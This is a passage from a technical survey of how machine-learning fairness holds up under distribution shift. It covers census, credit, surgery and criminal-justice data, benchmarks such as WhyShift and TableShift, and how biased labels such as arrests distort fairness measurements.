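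The bound for changes over time was higher than the actual change in the demographic parity gap, but of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the bound on demographic parity was useful only for some thresholds. These real data satisfy the assumptions only approximately, which makes the results reasonable but also means that the bounds are not guarantees in these cases. Chen and colleagues point out that adding the two results does not bound a shift combining both kinds without more information about the distributions in between.

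### Choosing the radius

The radius matters as much as the method, but none of these papers gives a general rule for setting it. One approach is to measure past shifts and allow for one of similar size. The Hellinger distances below come from examples in earlier sections.

| Change from source to target | Distance | Equal base rates in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 998 extra recidivists from COMPAS | 0.06 (labels only) | No |
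| Wages fall for younger applicants | 0.10 | No |
| German credit to a table with equal cells | 0.20 | Yes |
| German credit to a bank where 5% of loans go bad | 0.25 | No |

Kang and colleagues' certificate covers only the table with equal cells, the least realistic of the four targets, even though a radius of 0.25 looks large enough for all of them. The other three have unequal base rates, which the certificate excludes at any radius. The audit of Ehyaei and colleagues covers none of the four, because the cell proportions change in every one. These limitations are serious for lending and criminal justice, where groups usually differ in their recorded outcomes and those differences change over time. A user could drop the condition of equal base rates, but would then get only an ordinary bound on loss.

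For the Wasserstein distance, the radius also depends on the number and scale of the features. Wang and colleagues rescaled the features of Communities and Crime to a standard deviation of 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.03 to each. Across about 100 features, this noise moves a community by roughly 0.3, or 30 times the radius in the HELOC experiment. With categorical columns, the shortest route to the boundary may pass through impossible values, such as a borrower who is 30% a homeowner. The bound still holds then, but the shift that reaches it could never occur.

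Setting the radius by sample size, so that the set is likely to contain the population, works poorly with many features. Ehyaei and colleagues also show that the required radius shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/m}$ when the number of features $m$ is at least $2q$. With the 20 predictors of German credit, halving the radius would take about a million times as many records. Such a radius would also account only for sampling error, not for a change in the population itself.

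A model of how people respond to the classifier can also provide a limit. Chen and colleagues consider applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and who can raise them by at most $m$. Those just below the threshold $\tau$ try to cross it, and the closest are the most likely to succeed. The density ratio then has a variance of $2m/3$, so the covariate shift bound allows the gap to grow by $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)\,2m/3}$ for each group that responds. The published bound is too low because it omits the square root. If $\tau=0.5$, $m=0.1$ and only one group responds, the published bound is 1.7 percentage points, but that group's approval rate rises by 5 points. The corrected bound is 13 points.

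A user who cannot justify a particular radius can start from the largest acceptable gap instead. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a condition that gives the largest radius at which a classifier's gap stays within that limit. A lender could then compare that radius with how far its applicants' features moved within each cell in past years. Sorting applicants into cells requires repayment records, so the lender could make this comparison only for people who had received loans.

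## Shifts across years and places in census and other records

When a model trained in one US state is used in another, the population can differ in many ways at once. When Ding and colleagues released the American Community Survey tasks, they measured how moving a model between states affects its accuracy and fairness.

### From one state to another

Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosting models on 2018 income data from individual states, both without a fairness constraint and with thresholds adjusted to give white and Black people equal rates of positive predictions (demographic parity). They then tested each model in its own state and in the 49 others. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied substantially between states, and either could improve or worsen in a new state. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its own state could violate it in another. The same happened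 with equal opportunity, and with the other tasks, including employment.

The demographic parity gap can change only if the differences between the groups' features, such as education or occupation, change in the new state. Lower pay for the same job could change accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, but not the demographic parity gap.

An organisation that operates nationwide must also decide where to enforce parity. Ding and colleagues compared one model for the whole country with separate models for each state. The gap below is the nationwide rate of positive predictions for white people minus the rate for Black people, in percentage points.

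| Method | Accuracy, one model | Gap, one model | Accuracy, state models | Gap, state models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Changing the data before training | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Adjusting thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The state models were about one point more accurate. Adjusting thresholds nearly closed the national gap in both cases, but a national gap of zero can hide gaps within states. Suppose white people are evenly split between two states, with positive rates of 50% and 30%, and Black people's rates are 5 points lower in each state. If three quarters of Black people live in the first state, both groups have a national rate of 40%.

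### State models and a national model

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, trained linear classifiers on 2019 income data from each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and tested each one on the other 50 populations. They also trained a national model, leaving out the state on which they tested it. They compared the false positive and false negative rates for white people with those for Black people and for everyone else.

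The national model usually had smaller gaps than the state models. California's model was one of the better state models. In the other populations, its median gap between white and Black people was 8.1 points in false positive rates and 12.8 points in false negative rates. California has 197,193 records in this dataset and an unusually diverse population, which may have helped.

Puerto Rico's model also had a small difference in false negative rates, but this was because it predicted a low income for almost everyone in the protected groups. Only 12% of the people in its training data earned more than \$50,000.

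Ghodsi and colleagues then added two fairness methods: reweighting the training records and penalizing dependence on race. These reduced the gaps of both the state and national models, but the state models still varied more. The national model also kept large gaps between white and Black people in Missouri, Montana, Indiana, Iowa, South Dakota and Arkansas. Montana's result means little, because its data include only 20 Black people. If about a third of them are high earners, as in the state overall, changing the prediction for one high earner moves their false negative rate by about 15 points. Arkansas's gap is more reliable, because its data include about 1,500 Black people.

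To explain the differences, Ghodsi and colleagues measured how similar the states' features were. They concluded that models do better where the training and deployment populations are similar, but three states for which they give figures don't fit this pattern:

| State | Total distance from other states | Equalized odds gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 1.81 (lowest) | 0.35 |
| Idaho | 3.00 (median) | 0.17 |
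| Massachusetts | 17.72 (highest) | 0.30 |

Their distance measure compares only average feature values. It does not use the labels, so it cannot detect that the same job pays more in one state than in another.

### From one year to another

Ding and colleagues found much more stability over time. They trained income prediction models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method.

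Their test covers only four years and averages over the whole country, so changes in individual states can cancel out. Chen and colleagues compared the sexes within states over the same period and found cases where the gap grew. Wang and colleagues studied a longer period, from Adult to the 2015 census data. Their ordinary model kept about the same gap, while some of the fairness methods lost much of their advantage.

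### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark that separates the effects of changes in the features from the effects of changes in the relation between features and label. The method compares error rates on a mix of records that is common to the source and target.

Let $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ be the densities of the features in the source and target. The shared distribution $u$ has a density proportional to $p_s(x)p_t(x)/(p_s(x)+p_t(x))$, so it gives little weight to records that are rare in either population. Let $R_s(x)$ and $R_t(x)$ be a fixed model's error rates among source and target records with features $x$. The total increase in error is then

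$$\mathbb E_t[R_t]-\mathbb E_s[R_s]=\bigl(\mathbb E_u[R_s]-\mathbb E_s[R_s]\bigr)+\mathbb E_u[R_t-R_s]+\bigl(\mathbb E_t[R_t]-\mathbb E_u[R_t]\bigr).$$

The first and last parts come from changes in the features. The middle part compares error rates for the same features, so it comes from the change in the relation between features and labels. Liu and colleagues train a classifier to tell source records from target records in order to estimate the shared distribution.

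Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone with a low income. It makes an error when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid or approves one who defaults.

| | Low income | High income | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 30% | 70% | |
| Share of the target | 70% | 30% | |
| Share of the shared distribution | 50% | 50% | |
| Error rate in the source | 20% | 10% | 13% |
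| Error rate in the target | 30% | 15% | 25.5% |

The error rate rises by 12.5 points, from 13% to 25.5%. Changing the source's income mix to the shared one would add 2 points, replacing the source error rates with the target ones would add another 7.5, and changing to the target's income mix would add the last 3. The changed relation therefore accounts for 7.5 of the 12.5 points, or 60%.

This percentage depends partly on which income mix is used to compare the error rates. The source's mix would give 52%, and the target's 68%. If some kinds of record exist only in the target, the source has no similar records to compare them with, so the method counts their effect as a change in features.

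### What WhyShift found

Liu and colleagues trained more than 86,000 model configurations, using 22 methods, on five datasets: three census tasks, US traffic accidents and taxi rides. They identified 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between features and outcome accounted for more than half of the loss, although they give the figure as 80% in their introduction. The table shows some of their examples.

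| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy | Part from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Same address as a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 points | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
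| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift because they wanted an example with a strong change in the features. Among the natural shifts they studied, they found prominent feature changes only in comparisons over time.

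They think the relation often changes because the data lack an important feature. Their analysis of the move from California to Puerto Rico pointed to college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. These jobs require communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a survey column on English proficiency. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points and barely changed accuracy in California. The same column did not help significantly in South Dakota, so which feature helps depends on the target.

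Liu and colleagues also tested splits between demographic groups within one dataset, which are common in fairness research. On Adult, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. On both Adult and COMPAS, the error was not much higher than that of the best model for the target group, which suggests that the relation between features and label was similar across the groups. Success on such a split is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when it is trained on one state and applied to another.

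WhyShift includes several fairness methods, which use sex as the sensitive attribute in the census tasks. These methods showed no clear improvement over XGBoost, their underlying model. However, the main results cover only accuracy, worst-group accuracy and F1 scores, so they do not show whether a method that equalized the groups' error rates in the source still did so in the target. Researchers could test this by applying the split separately to each group's true and false positive rates.

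### TableShift and the change in labels

TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 tasks. The table gives the loss of accuracy for the best tuned gradient-boosting model.

| Outcome to predict | Source and target differ in | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in tutoring software | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | 22.6 |
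| Public health insurance | Disability | 14.5 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.4 |
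| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education | 1.3 |
| Income above \$56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Only five of these shifts are between places or institutions, and none is between years. The other ten split real records by a characteristic of the person or hospital stay, so they are constructed shifts. The three regional shifts each caused a loss of less than 3 points, which suggests that the large losses Liu and colleagues selected are not typical of shifts between places within the United States. Gardner and colleagues also selected for losses, keeping only tasks where accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount.

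In tests of 19 kinds of model, accuracy on the source and the change in the share of each label together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the target. The four tasks with the largest label changes also had the largest drops in accuracy. A label change can lower accuracy directly. For example, if 70% of source records but only 50% of target records are negative, the accuracy of a model that always predicts "negative" falls from 70% to 50%, the same 20 points by which the label share changed.

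The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the many models were all tested on the same 15 tasks. Most of the variance is probably between tasks, so the result rests on about 15 independent cases. It also can't predict a loss before deployment unless someone knows the label shares in the target.

Gardner and colleagues found no clear connection between the loss of accuracy and concept shift, which seems to contradict WhyShift. But a change in the relation between features and label usually changes the label shares too. In the data of Ghodsi and colleagues, 44% of workers in California earned more than \$50,000, compared with 12% in Puerto Rico. This would be a large label shift by TableShift's measure, and it can also be true that the changed relation caused 89% of the lost accuracy, as Liu and colleagues reported.

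The benchmarks also seem to give different results on whether models that are more accurate on the source are more accurate on the target. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across all tasks and models, but this partly reflects that some tasks are harder than others in both populations. Liu and colleagues compared many configurations within each shift. Source accuracy explained only 19% of the variance in target accuracy for the shift from California to Puerto Rico, but 84% for the constructed age shift.

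TableShift uses groups mainly to define the source and target. In the diabetes task, the 4.5-point loss measures how much less accurate a model is for racial groups it was not trained on. It doesn't show whether a model trained on all groups treats them equally, or whether the model misses more sick people or wrongly flags more healthy ones.

### Transferring fairness with unlabelled records

In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) tried to keep a model fair in a new state using records from that state that included features and group membership but no labels. Their method is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions.

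The method trains on labelled source records with LAFTR, which uses a second network to remove information about the group. It then selects records from both populations on which the model is confident and treats the predictions as labels. It alters the features of these records and trains the model to give the same predictions. An ordinary version of this step can favour groups where the model is already confident. An and colleagues therefore divide the records by group and predicted label, and give more weight to records from combinations with few confident predictions.

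For the census data, the alterations randomly change half of the ten features. They never change sex, occupation or class of worker. Age, education and working hours change only within a limited range, while other features, such as place of birth, can take any value. An and colleagues assume these changes do not affect whether someone earns more than \$50,000, but they admit better alterations may exist.

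The models were trained on 2018 income data from California, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and tested on the other states. LAFTR alone became unfair in those states. The new method had a smaller equalized odds gap in most states and slightly higher accuracy. It also had a smaller gap in most states than self-training without the group weights, so the weights seem to help.

The comparison with LAFTR alone is less convincing. An and colleagues describe using labelled target records to choose the best version of each self-trained model, but source records to choose the LAFTR model. The new method's advantage may therefore come partly from target labels that it is not supposed to need.

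Their theory also assumes that one correct rule assigns the labels in both populations. WhyShift's results for Puerto Rico and South Dakota suggest that this is false for income. If a model trained on Californian data wrongly but confidently predicts high incomes for teachers in Puerto Rico, self-training will reinforce the mistake.

Under further assumptions, An and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{odds}}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\bigl(\gamma+\mu+cR\bigr).$$

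Here $\Delta_{\text{odds}}$ is half the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates. The teacher is the first model in the self-training process, and $\gamma$ is the largest difference between its error rates in any two group-label cells. The parameter $\mu$ limits how often the new model may disagree with the teacher, and $R$ is the largest share of any cell for which altering the features can change the new model's prediction. The number $c$ describes how well the alterations connect similar records.

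The theorem requires the teacher's error rate to be below one third in every cell. If that rate can reach 20%, $c$ is at most 5. With $\gamma=0.02$, $\mu=0.05$ and $R=0.10$, the bound is 0.285, too high to be useful. Even the one-third limit is difficult to meet on this task, where Ding and colleagues' national model for 2018 missed 34% of white high earners and 48% of Black high earners.

### Ten years of surgery records

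Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) ran the longest recent test, in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using records of 1.7 million operations at hospitals for US veterans. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

At the start, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, but the true positive rate, the share of patients with a complication whom the model identified, was lower for women by 14 points for readmission and 18 points for pneumonia. Complications are rarer in women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting no complication.

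The accuracy gap between the sexes widened in all three original models. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell more for Black patients than for white patients. It had started 1.3 points higher for Black patients, so the gap presumably reversed as it grew.

Asiaee and Aryan's result implies that changes in base rates alone can't explain these trends, because the false positive rates rose. The share of operations on patients with renal failure rose from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% in the later years, and complicated hypertension rose from 5.9% to 10.5%, while deaths and pneumonia did not become more common. The models may therefore have flagged more patients who had no complication. The records don't show whether patients were sicker or doctors recorded more of their illnesses.

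Davis and colleagues also tested recalibrating each model whenever its predicted risks became inaccurate for the whole population, which happened two to six times depending on the model. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between the sexes almost to its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and had no effect on it for pneumonia. It did not close the racial gap for pneumonia either. The simplest recalibrations keep patients in the same order of risk, so for yes-or-no predictions they act like moving one threshold for everyone, and they can't correct a mistake that affects only one group.

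Even this dataset is small for some comparisons. It has about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and probably fewer than 1% of them led to death. The true positive rate for deaths among women is therefore estimated from fewer than 40 people per quarter.

### Credit scores and bank account fraud

Public data from lenders offer fewer natural tests. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports racial demographic parity gaps between 0.01 and 0.03 across test years, and equal opportunity gaps between 0.01 and 0.08. The largest changes were in the 2020 and 2021 data, where the researchers simulated a recession, so they show how the model responded to the simulation, not what happened to real borrowers. Recalibrating by group reduced the demographic parity gap by 0.026 on average.

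The Bank Account Fraud datasets look more suitable because they cover eight months of applications to open an account, but the records are synthetic. *Fair for a few* (2025) explains that the datasets' creators trained a generator on real bank data and added noise to protect privacy. A change between months may therefore reflect the real applications, the generator or both.

The data has six versions. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes using the first six months for training and the last two for testing. In one version, fraud is easier to detect in the majority group during the first six months because the creators added informative features for that period. This tests what happens when a model relies on information that later disappears, but the shift is artificial.

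Fraud is also so rare that even a million records can give imprecise error rates for small groups. That paper describes a test set of 100,000 records. At a fraud rate of 1.1%, a group that makes up 10% of applicants has only about 110 fraudulent applications in that set. If the model catches half of them, the 95% margin of error for the group's true positive rate is about ±9 percentage points.

### Covariate shift methods when the relation changes

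Methods for covariate shift assume that the relation between features and label stays the same. In the lender example, importance weighting would change the income mix but keep the source error rates. It would predict a target error rate of 17%, while the true rate is 25.5%, so it accounts for only 4 points of the 12.5-point increase.

Even without labels, a lender can measure the demographic parity gap among its new applicants and adjust the thresholds to close it. This works however much repayment rates have changed, although the decisions may become less accurate.

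Equal opportunity, by contrast, can be violated when only repayment rates change. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups have high incomes, and both groups start with the source repayment rates from the example. The true positive rate is 82% in both. If one group's repayment rates then change to those in the target, its true positive rate falls to 74%. Because the features have not changed, no method that uses only unlabelled records could detect the resulting 8-point gap.

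A small number of target labels can improve accuracy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested 7,650 pairs of states on three census tasks. They wrote each record as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. Further training on 32 labelled records from the target state improved performance on the public insurance task by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 hardest pairs. They used another 32 labelled records to choose the settings.

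Checking fairness takes many more labels than that. If the true positive rate is around 70% in both groups, estimating the equal opportunity gap to within 5 points takes about 650 people with positive labels in each group. In a state where 5% of workers are Black and a third of them are high earners, a random sample would need about 39,000 workers. Sampling the groups separately would reduce this to about 2,000 Black workers, plus a similar or smaller number of white workers.

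## Labels that record something other than the outcome of interest

The label in a dataset can also differ from the outcome that a lender or court cares about. For example, a court may care about whether a person commits a new offence, $Y^*$, when the recorded label, $Y$, is whether police arrest the person again. A model learns from $P(X,A,Y)$, but its users want it to be fair on $P(X,A,Y^*)$. The people and their features are the same in both, so this is a concept shift in the strict sense. It can change a fixed model's equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps but not its demographic parity gap. New data with the same kind of label do not reveal the problem.

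### Repayment by refused applicants

Credit data usually show repayment only for the people a lender accepted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The source is the accepted applicants, and the target is everyone who applies. As with biased sampling, the difference is a covariate shift if clerks decided using only the columns in the table, but it could be a concept shift if they also relied on an unrecorded interview. If they were stricter with one group in the interview, that group would look more reliable than it is. This may explain the low share of bad credits among foreign workers in German credit.

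Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It accepts 600 applicants from the first group, of whom 540 repay, and 300 from the second, of whom 285 repay. The recorded repayment rates are 90% and 95%. Among all applicants, the first group's rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94% and the second's from 28.5% to 98.5%, depending on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. German credit does not include the number of applicants the bank refused, so nobody can calculate these ranges for its young borrowers or foreign workers.

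### Re-arrest and reoffending

COMPAS and similar datasets use a new arrest as a proxy for a new offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often violent offences led to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white.

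| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

For these crimes, the label misses more offences by Black people than by white people. Much of the difference comes from where the offences happened. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders there were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that Black communities may trust the police less and so cooperate less.

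These rates cannot be used to correct COMPAS, because Florida is not among the 16 states and the COMPAS label also covers non-violent offences. Each label also describes a person rather than a single offence. If each offence led to an arrest independently at the overall rates, someone who committed three offences would have a 91% chance of at least one arrest if white and 80% if Black, a gap of 11 points compared with 14 for a single offence.

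For drug and traffic offences, which police often discover on patrol, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that the difference is in the opposite direction. In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) studied four risk scores using arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and included drug offences and drunk driving. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8% of each score's range.

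They then estimated the offences that had not led to an arrest. If police arrest someone for 20% of a group's offences of a certain type, ten arrests imply 50 offences. They took the arrest rates from national surveys and spread the estimated extra offences over people in the county's records. Among people with similar estimated offending, Black people's scores were higher by 4.5 to 11.0% of the range. The increase suggests that arrests overstate Black people's offending relative to white people's in this mix of crimes. This finding depends on applying national rates to one county and on how the researchers assigned the extra offences.

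### Crimes that never reach the police figures

In Communities and Crime, the label depends on crimes that police recorded. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that a crime can be missing from police records because nobody reported it or because the police did not record it. In an example from Kensington, police tended to accept reports from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. The paper combines reporting and recording into a single reporting rate because it is almost impossible to get separate figures from police forces.

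A modest difference in the share of crimes recorded can change a community's label. Suppose two towns each have 500 violent crimes per 100,000 residents. If 80% are recorded in one town and 70% in the other, their recorded rates are 400 and 350. With a cut at the median of about 374, the first town is labeled high-crime and the second low-crime. The table contains no count of unrecorded crimes, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much the share recorded differs between communities with different racial make-ups.

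*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studies how differences in victims' reporting of crime affect software that directs police patrols. Zilka and colleagues cite it among several works showing that uneven reporting or discovery of crime can produce unequal outcomes and feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore, treating recorded crimes as all crimes and applying one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions are unrealistic. A single rate lowers every neighbourhood's count by about the same proportion, so the simulation omits the differences in reporting that would distort comparisons between neighbourhoods.

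### How label errors change true positive rates

Let $T^*_a$ and $F^*_a$ be a model's true and false positive rates in group $a$, measured on the true outcomes. Let $w_a$ be the share of the group's recorded positives whose true outcome is negative. If label errors are unrelated to the model's predictions among people with the same group and true outcome, the measured true positive rate is

$$T_a=(1-w_a)\,T^*_a+w_a\,F^*_a.$$

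The measured rate is wrong only if some people labelled positive did not have the positive outcome. Suppose a model recommends which defendants to release, and the positive label is "no new arrest". This label wrongly includes people who reoffended without being arrested. In the table below, each group has 1,000 released defendants, of whom 400 reoffend. Police arrest 200 of the reoffenders in group 0 and 300 in group 1. In each group, both models recommend release for 30% of the reoffenders who are later arrested and 30% of those who are not.

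| Share recommended for release | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, people who do not reoffend | 480 of 600 (80%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 0 |
| Model 1, people with no new arrest | 540 of 800 (67.5%) | 510 of 700 (72.9%) | 5.4 points |
| Model 2, people who do not reoffend | 500 of 600 (83.3%) | 460 of 600 (76.7%) | 6.7 points |
| Model 2, people with no new arrest | 560 of 800 (70%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 0 |

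Model 1 treats the groups equally, while Model 2 is harder on people in group 1 who do not reoffend. In arrest data, however, Model 1 appears to favour group 1 and Model 2 appears to treat the groups equally, so a researcher who used that data to choose the fairer model would choose Model 2.

The result changes if "new arrest" is the positive label. Everyone with that label reoffended, so $w_a$ is zero and the measured true positive rate is correct. Both models classify 70% of reoffenders in each group as risky, and the rate measured from arrests is also 70%. The label errors affect the false positive rate instead, so the measured equalized odds gap is still wrong.

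Even this reassurance depends on label errors being unrelated to the model's predictions. Suppose half of a group's reoffenders live in a heavily policed area, where police arrest 90% of them and the model classifies 90% as risky. Elsewhere, police arrest 30% and the model classifies 50% as risky. The model classifies 70% of all the group's reoffenders as risky, but the rate appears to be 80% when measured only on those arrested. Most of them come from the heavily policed area, where the model classifies more reoffenders as risky.

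### When a fairness constraint raises accuracy

If labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate on the true outcomes. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider training data in which some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels have been changed to negative. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training for accuracy with an equal opportunity constraint still finds the best possible model for the true outcomes.

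Suppose a lender's applicants fall into two groups, one of them disadvantaged, and the best possible rule approves half of each group. In both groups, 80% of the applicants it approves would repay, compared with 20% of those it refuses. The training data wrongly record as defaulters a random half of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay. Among the disadvantaged applicants whom the best rule would approve, the recorded repayment rate is therefore only 40%, so a model trained purely for accuracy refuses the whole group.

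Equal opportunity prevents a rule from refusing every repayer in the smaller group, because the rule would then have to refuse every repayer in the larger group too, which would reduce accuracy too much. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it approves 80% of repayers in each group and random label changes do not affect that rate.

| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
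|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 78.8% | 72.5% |
| With equal opportunity | 76.3% | 80.0% |

Let $r$ be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, $\eta$ the best rule's error rate and $\nu$ the share of positive labels changed. If no records are missing, the method works when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\bigl[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\bigr]>0.$$

In the example, the left side is 0.40. If the groups were the same size and 90% of the repayers in one of them were not recorded as repayers, the left side would be −0.12, and the constrained model would refuse everyone in both groups.

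The proof also assumes unlimited data, equal true base rates, and label changes that are random among the group's positives. The best rule must approve the same share of each group and err equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution, provided the most accurate model of the chosen type is fair and robust and the amount of bias meets certain conditions.

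The assumption of randomness is hard to defend for arrests, because the rates that Fogliato and colleagues measured vary so much by city and offence. The constraint must also equalize rates within the group whose recorded labels are all correct, which in the release example is people with a new arrest. Equalizing rates among people without a new arrest would favour Model 2.

Other constraints can rule out the best model. In the lending example, the best rule violates equalized odds because its recorded false positive rate is 20% in the larger group and 40% in the disadvantaged one. Demographic parity would work in this example, because the best rule approves half of each group regardless of the labels. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity also fails, which is true if positive records are missing.

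The lender cannot confirm any of this with a test set that has the same bias. The recorded data would look the same if nobody had changed a label and the disadvantaged group really repaid half as often. In that case, the figures in the first column of the table would be the true accuracies, and the constraint would lower accuracy by 2.5 points. To tell the two cases apart, the lender needs information from outside the dataset, such as a reliable check of some of the labels.

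### Tests with deliberately biased training data

Researchers often treat the recorded labels as correct and add errors only to the training data. *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022) explains that this is necessary because nobody can observe the ideal labels in real data. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports an earlier test of this kind, in which two fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as the researchers added errors. Two methods designed for noisy labels had steadier predictive performance but larger fairness gaps.

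In the broadest comparison, *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) tested nine fairness methods on Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS, German credit and a synthetic dataset, changing only the disadvantaged group's training records. In 100 settings, they kept 10% to 100% of the group's positive records and, separately, 10% to 100% of its negative ones. In another ten, they changed between 0% and 90% of its positive labels to negative. They ran every setting five times.

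Many methods became less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the original data was often both more accurate and fairer than fairness methods trained on the biased data. Three methods were consistently stable: reweighing, an adaptive version of it, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models on reweighted data and chooses among them at random. Adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient often had one of the three smallest average fairness gaps over the 100 settings with missing records, and all three methods often had one of the three smallest standard deviations. Grid search, a version of exponentiated gradient without the random choice, was very unstable. Post-processing for equalized odds kept a steady equal opportunity gap, but its error rate varied.

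It makes sense that reweighing succeeded, because removing or changing a group's positive records lowers its apparent base rate, and reweighing makes the groups' base rates equal again. In the lending example, counting each recorded repayer in the disadvantaged group three times is enough to recover the best rule. But Blum and Stangl show that reweighing can fail when records are missing and labels are also wrong, a combination that Sharma and colleagues did not test.

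They also prove a bound on the loss of a model trained with reweighing when records are missing. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the smallest group-label cell divided by that of the largest. Even with unlimited data, the bound is $16/\alpha^3$ times the lowest possible loss. For German credit with the conventional sex groups, which this study used, $\alpha$ is 109/499 and the factor is about 1,500. Even with four equal cells the factor would be 16, so the bound limits the error rate only if the best model is wrong less than 6.25% of the time. The evidence for reweighing therefore comes from the experiments.

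Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, or removed the group from training, and reported the effect on models without a fairness method. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression over ten runs. The last column shows how well the other features predict the group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

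| Dataset and attribute | Original labels | 20% changed | All changed | Group removed | Predictability of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
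| ACS employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

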